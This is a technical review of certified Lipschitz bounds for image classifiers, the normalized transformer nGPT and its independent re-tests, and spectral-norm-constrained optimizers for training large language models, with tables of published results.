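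If the loss measures reconstruction quality, the program has to run the fixed-point iteration at every training step. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) found that 10 to 20 iterations were enough in most cases, depending on L, but usually ran 50 to 100 to keep its comparison with other methods fair.

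## How much accuracy do image classifiers with certified Lipschitz bounds give up?

LipNeXt, a 2026 family of image classifiers with a certified Lipschitz bound, correctly classifies up to 92.7 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, about as many as an ordinary residual network. On ImageNet it classifies at most 57 percent correctly, compared with about 76 percent for ResNet-50, a standard network without a bound. Researchers use the bound to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter the classifier's answer. For the smallest size of change in common use, LipNeXt's answer is both correct and provably stable on 82 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 41 percent of ImageNet images.

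### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a ResNet-56 whose top score on one CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 higher than the next. A change of length 0.07 to the image erased that lead.

The length of a change to an image is the Euclidean norm of the change over all the color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests on CIFAR-10 often use lengths of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A change of length 36/255 can shift one color value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 steps each.

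Training on adversarial examples makes a network harder to fool, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to untried attacks, and stronger attacks have broken many defenses that once seemed effective. Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so it is too slow for large networks. A Lipschitz bound gives a more conservative proof of robustness that requires only the scores from a single run of the network.

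### The margin certificate

Suppose that the class scores (logits) have Lipschitz bound L and that the top score leads the runner-up by m. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. Let a be the fall in the top score and b the rise in another score. Then a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖², and a + b is largest when a and b both equal L‖δ‖/√2. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖, and the answer cannot change as long as

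‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

For example, suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and L = 2. The lead is 2, so the certified radius is 2/(2√2) ≈ 0.71. At worst, a change of length 0.5 would lower the top score to 4.29 and raise the second to 3.71.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and built a training method on it. The method adds √2 · cL to every score except the correct one before computing the loss, where c is the desired radius and L is the network's Lipschitz bound. The loss is therefore low only when the correct score exceeds the others by enough to certify that radius. Because the loss includes L, training also pushes the bound down.

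Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method raised the median certified radius of a small network from 0.012 to 1.02. With ordinary training, the Lipschitz bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, compared with 1.4 times with their method. Attacks on the ordinarily trained network succeeded at a median distance of 0.97, slightly less than the new network's median certified radius.

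A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. As *LiST* (2026) explains, this is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, while attack tests, such as the one Newhouse and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, give an upper limit.

### Why early bounded networks were weak

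*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) used a soft orthogonality penalty on each weight matrix to control the Lipschitz constant, though a soft penalty does not guarantee a bound. The paper reported state-of-the-art accuracy and better resistance to adversarial examples.

Tsuzuku and colleagues later compared the methods on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The Parseval network classified 98.3 percent of unaltered images correctly and 71.4 percent under attacks of length 0.2, no better than a network with plain weight decay (98.3 and 72.4 percent). Their own method scored 96.4 and 86.9 percent. Their bound accounts for batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs and can undo a limit on the weights. Even so, the median certified radius was only 0.029, and raising it above 0.08 lowered accuracy to 86 percent.

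The ReLU activation causes a different problem because it blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, which usually makes the gradient shorter. If every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, the weights can't restore the lost length as the gradient passes back through the layers. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if such a ReLU network has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear.

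Limiting each weight matrix to spectral norm 1 can keep a ReLU network from reaching the slope its Lipschitz bound permits. For example, |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the two weight matrices in that network each have spectral norm √2. Scaling both down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope. In a classifier, gentler slopes reduce the top class's lead over the runner-up, which shrinks the radius within which the prediction is certified.

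Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the gradient's norm. With groups of two, a network can compute |x| using weights of norm 1 by mapping x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting the pair, and combining the results. In a harder test with 512 inputs and seven layers, where a perfect score was 1, ReLU scored 0.49, sorting in pairs scored 0.88, and sorting the whole layer scored 1.00.

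"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" makes the weight matrices orthogonal, because limiting only the largest singular value lets the others shrink the gradient. It proves that GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar-valued function with Lipschitz constant 1, but the proof limits a matrix norm other than the spectral norm.

ReLU can also work if the network has residual connections. The block x + 2 ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which is useful here even though it made the block a bad choice for an invertible network. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate every scalar function with that constant.

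### Orthogonal convolutions

In an image classifier's convolutional layers, making the flattened kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) introduced BCOP, which builds an orthogonal convolution by chaining smaller orthogonal pieces. The set of orthogonal convolutions has separate parts, and training in small steps cannot move between them, but doubling the number of channels avoids this problem.

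Trockman and Kolter (2021) used a Fourier transform to turn a convolution with wraparound edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, then applied the Cayley transform to each matrix. SOC, from the same year, uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution, which it computes as a series. According to Brau and colleagues, SOC has to recompute the terms of this series for every input, which makes the trained network slower.

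Other layers are only nearly orthogonal but take less computation. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduced AOL, which divides each column of W by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of WᵀW. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), both sums are 25 + 20 = 45, and dividing both columns by √45 gives singular values of 1 and 0.33. The norm of the rescaled matrix never exceeds 1, and training tends to make the columns nearly perpendicular. SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023), uses a similar rescaling inside a residual block.

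### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced convolutions with shifts. They proved that a convolution on one channel, with wraparound edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution moves the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, which it trains directly on the Stiefel manifold. The updates are small, so a few terms of a power series usually approximate the matrix exponential well enough, and an exact polar retraction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

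The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. Clean accuracy counts all correct answers, and the other columns give certified accuracy. LiResNet is a residual network with a penalty on its Lipschitz bound, and BRONet builds orthogonal convolutions from reflections.

| Model | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC (2021) | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
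| AOL (2022) | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2023) | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Much of the progress since 2021 came from better training and more data. In the BRONet paper's comparison of seven kinds of layer, using networks of similar size all trained with generated images, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4 to 78.3 percent. The Cayley layer reached 77.7 percent, close to BRONet's own layer.

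ImageNet remains much harder.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that LipNeXt gains 3 points in certified accuracy, but their comparison leaves out the BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt leads that model by only half a point and has about 23 times as many parameters. It has a clearer lead over LiResNet at radius 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt reached 22.4 percent certified accuracy and LiResNet reached 14.2. Even radius 1 is a small change for a 224 × 224 picture. Spread evenly over all the color values, it changes each one by less than 1/255 of its range.

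All these figures assume that the computed bound is correct. In an audit described by Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues got the reference software for GloRo, an earlier certification method, to certify 98.42 percent of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58. But they also found adversarial examples within that distance. Power iteration can cause such errors by underestimating the bound, which makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids power iteration but trains in 16-bit arithmetic, so its certificates also depend on rounding errors staying small.

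### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify an ordinary classifier without limiting its weights. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This too is a Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over the noise smooths the classifier so much that Φ⁻¹(p₁) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, whatever network is underneath.

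Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used randomized smoothing to certify 37 percent of ImageNet test images at radius 1 in 2019, compared with 22.4 percent for LipNeXt in 2026. But smoothing estimates probabilities from samples, so its guarantee holds only with high confidence, and certifying one image took them about 100,000 runs of the network. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs one run, and its guarantee is deterministic. Smoothing is therefore the stronger choice for ImageNet when computing time matters little, while bounded networks suit systems that must respond quickly.

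### Does the bound itself cost accuracy?

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue that a Lipschitz bound need not lower accuracy. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing its scores by L gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same decisions. The bound limits how steep the scores are but lets the boundary between classes take any shape. To demonstrate this, they trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels.

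Some researchers blame the poor accuracy of earlier bounded networks partly on the training loss. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance of 1 apart, and a single score f decides between the classes, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)) for the first. With Lipschitz constant 1, the two images' scores can differ by at most 1, so the best balanced choice is 0.5 and −0.5. Both images are then classified correctly, but the correct class gets a probability of only 0.62 in each case. The loss stays high, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, even at the expense of harder images.

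Multiplying the scores by a constant τ inside the loss fixes this. With τ = 20, the same two images get probabilities of 0.99995, and training can concentrate on images the network still misclassifies. With a small τ, training favors large margins on typical images, and the network can treat rare kinds of images as noise. A small convolutional network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached 88.2 percent on CIFAR-10 when τ or the required margin was tuned for accuracy.

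The rescaling argument is correct, but it concerns only clean accuracy. Rescaling an ordinary network preserves its accuracy but shrinks its margins by the same factor as its Lipschitz bound, so its certificates remain nearly useless. The random-label experiment shows that a bounded network can fit difficult training data, but it provides little evidence about accuracy on new images or the size of certified radii.

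LipNeXt's results on ImageNet support the claim that the loss sets the trade-off. Its two largest models share an architecture and a Lipschitz bound of 1, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained one for certificates at a radius of 36/255 and the other for certificates at a radius of 1. The model trained for the smaller radius had 57 percent clean accuracy, and the other had 41 percent. Most of the 19-point gap between the more accurate model and ResNet-50 is harder to attribute, since those networks also differ in architecture and training. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's accuracy is less than a point below the 93.3 percent of Behrmann and colleagues' unconstrained residual network, but LipNeXt was trained with generated images, and the best ordinary classifiers now exceed 99 percent.

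It is also unclear whether bounded networks have more trouble fitting their training data or generalizing from it. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) identifies fitting as the bigger challenge. This matches LipNeXt's results on 400 ImageNet classes, where making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, doubling the width raised clean accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 percent but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent, which suggests overfitting.

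More training data improves certified accuracy most at large radii. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 points at 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. But the returns diminish as the dataset grows. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy, so a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

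## Do transformers learn faster when their vectors are kept on a sphere?

nGPT, the normalized transformer, is a language model design that keeps its weight vectors, and the vectors that pass between its blocks, at length 1. All of these vectors therefore lie on a sphere. The goal is faster training, not certified robustness. nGPT does learn faster than an ordinary transformer in most tests, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, reported that it reached the same loss in 4 to 20 times fewer training steps. Independent tests have since found factors between about 1.3 and 4, and a 2026 test on a model with 30 billion parameters found a factor of about 2.

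### Earlier work on directions and lengths

Salimans and Kingma introduced weight normalization in 2016. It writes each row of a weight matrix as

w = g · v/‖v‖,

where v is a learned vector and g is a learned number that sets the row's length. Rescaling v does not change w, so the gradient for v is always perpendicular to v. A plain gradient step therefore makes v longer. For example, a step of 0.1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 gives a length of 1.005. As v grows, steps of the same size turn it less and less. nGPT avoids this drift by returning its weight vectors to length 1 after every step.

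In 2017, Liu and colleagues proposed hyperspherical learning, in which a layer's output depends on the angles between its inputs and weights. Karras and colleagues (2024) used normalization techniques very similar to nGPT's to greatly improve the training of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In 2023, Loshchilov tried controlling the norms of whole transformers, which sped up training but left the attention matrices with some singular values far smaller than others. Normalizing the individual vectors inside each matrix reduced that problem.

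### How nGPT works

In a transformer of width d, the hidden state h at each position is a vector with d entries. nGPT normalizes every weight vector with d entries to length 1. These vectors are the rows of the matrices that read the hidden state, such as those for queries and keys, and the columns of the matrices that write a block's result back to it. The token embeddings also have length 1.

An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to h. If the outputs were independent vectors of length 1, h would have a length of about 7 after 48 blocks, and a later block would need a much larger output to have the same influence. nGPT instead moves h part of the way toward the block's output:

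h ← Norm(h + α(b − h)),

where b is the block's output rescaled to length 1, and Norm rescales the result to length 1 again. Suppose h = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and α = 0.2. The sum is (0.8, 0.2), and rescaling it gives (0.97, 0.24), a turn of 14 degrees. Moving exactly a fifth of the way along the sphere would turn h by 18 degrees. Loshchilov and colleagues tried that version too, but it took 10 percent more time per step and gave about the same loss.

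The model learns a separate α for each coordinate in each block. In the 1-billion-parameter model, α averaged about 0.20 in attention blocks and 0.32 in MLP blocks, so each block made only a modest correction to h.

When h and the rows of a matrix all have length 1, each output is the cosine of an angle and lies between −1 and 1. This range is too narrow in several places, so nGPT adds learned scales:

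- **Logits.** With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and logits between −1 and 1, the model could never give any token a probability above 0.023 percent. nGPT therefore multiplies each token's logit by a learned number. These numbers averaged about 61 at the end of one training run.
- **MLP units.** The cosine between two random vectors with 1,024 entries is typically about 0.025. The MLP's nonlinear function, SiLU, is almost a straight line for inputs that small. nGPT multiplies the inputs by √d, which is 32 here, and by a learned scale for each unit.
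- **Queries and keys.** nGPT rescales each query and key to length 1 and multiplies its entries by learned scales. An ordinary transformer divides the dot products by √d_k before the softmax, where d_k is the number of entries in a query. nGPT multiplies by √d_k instead, because dot products of unit vectors are so much smaller. With d_k = 64, a division by 8 becomes a multiplication by 8.

Most of these scales need little or no learning. Fixing the MLP, query and key scales at 1 and using a single learned number for all the logits raised the loss by only 0.4 percent.

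nGPT has none of the usual normalization layers, with their learned scale for each coordinate. It also drops weight decay, since rescaling the weights to length 1 would undo the shrinkage, and it needs no warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Large training programs often keep a second copy of the weights for the optimizer. The program must normalize that copy too, and forgetting to do so is a common bug.

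### The claim of 4 to 20 times fewer steps

Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. To reach the same loss, the ordinary model needed about 4 times as many training steps as nGPT with texts of 1,000 tokens, 10 times as many with 4,000 and 20 times as many with 8,000. In one comparison at 4,000 tokens, nGPT took 20,000 steps to reach the loss that the ordinary model reached after 200,000 steps (about 400 billion tokens).

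Each nGPT training step took 80 percent longer than a standard GPT step with a context of 4,000 tokens and 60 percent longer with 8,000, partly because the new normalization code was not yet optimized. The 10-fold and 20-fold reductions in training steps therefore amount to speedups of about 5.6 and 12.5 times in computing time.

The baseline was a transformer trained with AdamW. Loshchilov and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both models, but the baseline was weak because it stored its weight matrices in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and did not normalize queries and keys.

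In bfloat16, neighboring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase an update of 0.00005 to a weight of that size. In notes published with their code, Loshchilov and colleagues wrote that switching from 32-bit to bfloat16 storage affected nGPT only moderately but greatly harmed the ordinary model. They expected nGPT's speedup over the ordinary model to be smaller with 32-bit weights.

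### Independent tests

JoeLi12345 (2025), a GitHub user sponsored by Nous Research, tested this in a reproduction also titled *nGPT*. With 32-bit weights and 0.5 billion parameters, nGPT performed much as it had in the original work, but the ordinary model did better than it had there. The speedup fell to a factor of between 1.5 and 2 with a context length of 1,000 tokens, and about 4 with 4,000. These estimates, read from graphs by eye, are for training runs of about 200 billion tokens, half as long as the original runs. Since the speedup grows with the length of training, the shorter runs may explain part of the drop.

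Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, tested how much the second weakness mattered by adding query and key normalization to the baseline. Their models also had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 70 billion tokens. On average, nGPT was 1.8 times faster than the baseline without this normalization, but only 1.29 times faster than the baseline with it. Each nGPT step took almost 10 percent longer, so in computing time nGPT was about 1.2 times faster than the normalized baseline.

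Another experiment by Franke and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Query and key normalization alone improved an ordinary model by 2.1 percent, while the full nGPT design improved it by 3.0 percent, so the simple addition gave more than two thirds of nGPT's benefit. When Loshchilov and colleagues removed this normalization from nGPT, the loss rose by only 0.12 percent and each training step took 12 percent less time, but the model did worse on texts longer than those it had trained on.

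Repeating the training data may also affect the speedup. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so the longest runs in 2024 went through it up to 50 times. Franke and colleagues never repeated any text. They suggest that this, shorter training and shorter texts are possible reasons for their smaller speedups, but they did not test each separately.

Keeping every vector at exactly length 1 may not be necessary. Franke and colleagues' own model, anGPT, lets weight vectors be shorter than 1 and replaces many normalization steps with constant factors. It learned 1.4 times faster than the stronger baseline, and each step took only about 3 percent longer. Its loss fell with added computation at nearly the same rate as the baseline's, so its advantage did not clearly grow with scale.

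### Why nGPT tolerates coarse rounding

*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) helps explain why 16-bit storage had exaggerated the speedup. It compares ordinary and normalized models in a 4-bit format, which rounds far more coarsely than bfloat16. Individual weights and activations had about the same relative rounding error in both designs, but the signal-to-noise ratio was about five times as high in nGPT's dot products, each a sum of 4,096 terms.

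In both designs, the rounding errors of the terms are almost independent, so they largely cancel. The terms themselves have a slight positive correlation, averaging 0.0013 in nGPT and 0.00009 in the ordinary model. Even correlations this small matter in a long sum, because the variance of a sum of D equally variable terms with average correlation ρ is about 1 + Dρ times what it would be without correlation. That factor is 6.4 for nGPT and 1.4 for the ordinary model, which accounts for most of the measured difference.

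Adding random noise to all the weights also raised the ordinary model's loss 3.5 times as fast as nGPT's. The paper does not explain why training on the sphere produces these correlations. Its results suggest that nGPT's advantage is partly that it tolerates low precision, which would make the design more useful as training moves to 4-bit hardware.

### The 2026 recipe

*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) applied the design to much larger models of the Nemotron-3 type. These models combine attention with Mamba-2 blocks, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each position with every earlier one. They also use a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, or experts, so only part of the model is active for any one token.

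| Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Validation loss, ordinary | Validation loss, nGPT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.21 billion | 88 billion | 1.6435 | 1.5881 | 3.4% |
| 2 billion | 0.37 billion | 140 billion | 1.5230 | 1.4829 | 2.6% |
| 4 billion | 0.61 billion | 215 billion | 1.4330 | 1.3928 | 2.8% |
| 7 billion | 0.91 billion | 310 billion | 1.3680 | 1.3310 | 2.7% |
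| 14 billion | 1.74 billion | 560 billion | 1.2827 | 1.2489 | 2.6% |
| 30 billion | 3.23 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2113 | 1.1754 | 3.0% |

The largest nGPT model reached the ordinary model's final loss with about half as many tokens. The overhead was about 6 percent, far below that of the 2024 version, so computing time fell by nearly as much. The advantage showed no clear trend with model size and persisted at 30 billion parameters, whereas many training improvements disappear as models grow. However, the dataset had only about 500 billion unique tokens, so the largest models saw most of their training text at least twice, which complicates the comparison.

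### How much of the gain comes from the sphere?

The ordinary and nGPT models in the 2026 comparison differed in much more than normalization. The ordinary models used AdamW and a learning rate that stayed constant for a long time before falling. The nGPT models used a learning rate that fell quickly at first, to 64 percent of its peak after a tenth of the decay period and 21 percent by the midpoint. Their optimizer, GatedAdam, gives larger updates than Adam to weights with very small gradients. The nGPT recipe also limits how far a weight vector can turn in one step, uses higher learning rates for the experts and the router, adds a little random noise to some weights, and changes how gradients pass back through the logit scales.

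Loshchilov and Ginsburg tested only some of these changes separately. On models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, GatedAdam's new setting reduced the number of tokens needed by 15 to 20 percent. The random noise lowered the loss by at most 0.1 percent. They did not try the new schedule on the ordinary model or the old schedule on nGPT, and they say they lacked the computing power for an exhaustive comparison. If the gating saves as much at 30 billion parameters, the other changes, including the normalization, account for a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 of the total factor of 2.

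Franke and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of normalization, since all of their models used the same type of schedule and closely related optimizers. Their factor of 1.29 is therefore better evidence than the factor of 2 about the effect of keeping vectors on a sphere, although it may not hold for a much larger hybrid model.

Normalizing the weights may matter more than normalizing the hidden states. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), a paper on small hybrid language models, found that weight normalization alone gave higher accuracy on reasoning tasks than full nGPT, with slightly worse perplexity. Removing weight normalization from nGPT raised perplexity from 17.45 to 19.38 in one model and from 17.25 to 18.96 in another. The extra normalization of activations increased training time by more than 30 percent. Fixing the lengths of the weights also changes the effective learning rate,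 which could explain part of the gain instead of the sphere itself.

Fixing the vectors' lengths did not make the best learning rate predictable, either. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) found that the original nGPT's best learning rate shifted as models became wider or trained for longer. Their version, νGPT, uses simple rules to adjust for this. The rules halve the learning rate when the model trains on eight times as many tokens, and divide it by a further 2.8 for most weight matrices when the model is four times as wide. With these rules, a learning rate tuned on a small model also worked on larger ones, and the losses were as good as those of a well-tuned nGPT. The rules reduce the compute needed for tuning but do not make nGPT learn much faster.

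### Unit vectors do not give a Lipschitz bound

A matrix whose rows all have length 1 can still have a spectral norm above 1. If its n rows are identical, the norm is √n. In nGPT's smaller model, the first MLP matrices have 4,096 rows of 1,024 entries, so their spectral norms can be as high as 64. The norms must also be at least 2, because at most 1,024 of the rows can be perpendicular to one another. The learned scales then multiply some of these matrices' outputs by 30 or more.

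Rescaling a block's output to length 1 can also magnify small differences. The vectors (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are 0.0014 apart, but after rescaling they are 1.41 apart, a thousand times as far. Nothing in nGPT's design keeps a block's output away from zero, so this magnification has no upper limit. The hidden state always has length 1, but a tiny change in the input could still point it in a very different direction. nGPT therefore provides no useful Lipschitz certificate by itself.

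## Do fixed matrix norms make large language models more stable to train?

Fixing the norms of weight matrices keeps activations steady and allows training to work at learning rates where some ordinary runs fail. But in models that already have normalization layers, it improves loss only slightly, because the two methods have many of the same effects.

### What goes wrong in large runs

The most visible sign of instability is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that can ruin a training run. Developers can resume from a saved copy of the model, but the spike may come back.

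Another common problem is exploding attention logits, the dot products of queries and keys that go into the softmax. They scale with both the query and key weight matrices, so if both matrices grow tenfold, the logits grow a hundredfold. Once one logit exceeds another by 20, the softmax gives the smaller one a relative weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and almost no gradient is left to correct a mistake. Outlier activations, a few entries far larger than the rest, make low-precision formats round the ordinary entries more coarsely.

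The usual remedies act on the vectors. An RMSNorm layer divides a vector by its RMS norm and multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ. QK-norm applies this to queries and keys before their dot product. Softcapping replaces a logit z with c · tanh(z/c), which never exceeds c. With c = 50, a logit of 10 becomes 9.9 and a logit of 500 becomes 50. QK-Clip instead shrinks the query and key weights whenever the logits exceed a set limit.

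Xie and colleagues regard several of these remedies as patches for uncontrolled weight size. They designed the Spectral Sphere optimizer (SSO) to control that size directly.

### How SSO works

SSO holds each hidden weight matrix at spectral norm R = c√(output width / input width), so that its RMS-to-RMS norm is c. Of several values tested, c = 2 gave the lowest loss.

To first order, a small update Δ changes the spectral norm by u₁ᵀΔv₁, where u₁ and v₁ are the output and input directions of the largest singular value. SSO therefore looks for the update direction Φ of spectral norm 1 that lowers the loss fastest while keeping u₁ᵀΦv₁ = 0. Manifold Muon handles its tangent condition by adding a term with an unknown symmetric matrix to the gradient. SSO does the same with a single unknown number λ:

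Φ = msign(M + λu₁v₁ᵀ),

where M is the momentum. As λ increases, u₁ᵀΦv₁ rises from −1 to 1 and never falls, so the program can find the zero by repeatedly halving an interval, usually five to seven times. It then subtracts ηRΦ from the weights and multiplies the matrix by R/‖W‖ to remove the small remaining error in the norm.

For example, let W be a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.5, let R = 1, and let M have rows (3, 2) and (1, 1). Muon's direction has rows (0.97, 0.24) and (−0.24, 0.97). Most of that step shrinks the largest singular value, which the rescaling then undoes. With λ = −2, SSO's direction has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and does not change the largest singular value to first order. For η = 0.1, after rescaling, the SSO step lowers the loss by about 0.36 to first order, and the Muon step lowers it by about 0.08.

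The difference should be much smaller for a matrix with thousands of singular directions, because the condition applies to only one of them. This would explain why MuonSphere, which sets λ = 0 and just rescales the weights, does nearly as well as SSO.

### The SSO training runs

Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with each optimizer. The table gives the average accuracy on eight language tasks.

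| Optimizer | Steps to reach AdamW's final loss | Average accuracy (%) | Step time compared with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | – | 54.75 | 2% shorter |
| Muon | 12% fewer | 55.26 | – |
| MuonSphere | – | 56.19 | 1% longer |
| SSO | 19% fewer | 56.35 | 11% longer |

MuonSphere achieved 85 percent of SSO's accuracy gain over Muon with a small fraction of the extra computation. SSO's steps take longer, so its advantage over Muon disappears when measured by computing time. To reach the same loss, SSO needed about 92 percent of AdamW's time and Muon about 90 percent. This comparison used the learning rate that was best for AdamW. Muon and SSO both do better at twice that rate, so tuning the rate for each optimizer might change the result.

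The optimizers differed more clearly in activation size than in loss. The activations stayed the same size throughout training with SSO and drifted slightly in size with Muon. With AdamW, the largest attention activations and the typical MLP activations grew to about 100 times their size with the other optimizers.

Results were similar for a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token. A mixture-of-experts model wastes capacity if its router sends most tokens to a few experts, so Xie and colleagues measured how far the load on the busiest expert exceeded the average. SSO had the most even loads and the lowest validation loss, while AdamW's loads were uneven, with frequent spikes. In a stress test with 200 layers instead of the usual 28, AdamW's loss spiked repeatedly, and SSO had the smoothest curve and the lowest loss.

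SSO also made the learning rate easier to choose. Its best learning rate stayed about the same in models from 70 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while Muon's shifted with width.

Despite the criticism of patches, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept both RMSNorm and QK-norm. The runs therefore show what the constraint adds to normalization, but give little evidence about whether it could replace normalization.

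A calculation shows why the two can complement each other. Suppose c = 2, each query has 128 entries, and the input to the attention block has RMS norm 1. The constraint then limits every logit to 2² × √128 ≈ 45, even without QK-norm. But if the input's RMS norm grew to 10, the limit would rise to about 4,500, so something else must control the size of the input.

### Removing some of the normalization layers

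An and colleagues tested the overlap more directly with their optimizer, MACRO, which works on either the Frobenius sphere or the spectral sphere. MACRO projects the momentum onto the tangent space, takes the matrix sign, scales the result to the chosen radius, and rescales the weights after the step. It does not search for λ, so its step is only roughly tangent. In the 2 × 2 example, the top-left entry of the spectral version's direction is −0.32, but it would be 0 if the direction were exactly tangent.

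MACRO's spectral version can save a lot of time compared with SSO. It used the GPUs' arithmetic capacity 2.45 times as efficiently as SSO in An and colleagues' software, which lacked the specialized code that held SSO's overhead to 11 percent.

An and colleagues removed the standard RMSNorm layers, with their learned scales, from a 330-million-parameter model. They kept QK-norm and a few normalization steps without learned scales, and added another inside each MLP. The table shows the validation loss at each learning rate.

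| Optimizer | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.912 | 2.849 | 2.823 | 2.813 | diverged |
| MACRO, Frobenius sphere | 2.901 | 2.825 | 2.787 | 2.758 | 2.781 |
| MACRO, spectral sphere | 2.820 | 2.768 | 2.747 | 2.739 | 2.819 |

The constrained runs were more stable and reached a lower loss. However, Muon's loss was still falling as the learning rate rose to 0.01, and its best learning rate may lie in the untested range between 0.01 and 0.03. The difference between the best losses may therefore be slightly smaller than the table shows.

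The constraint mattered much less in models with the standard RMSNorm layers. Across models with 240 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters, the better version of MACRO lowered the loss by only 0.005 to 0.011 compared with Muon. It lowered the loss by 0.074 in the model without the RMSNorm layers, though this comparison is rough because the models differ in size. Hyperball, which rescales the weights to a fixed Frobenius norm after each Muon step, did about as well as MACRO.

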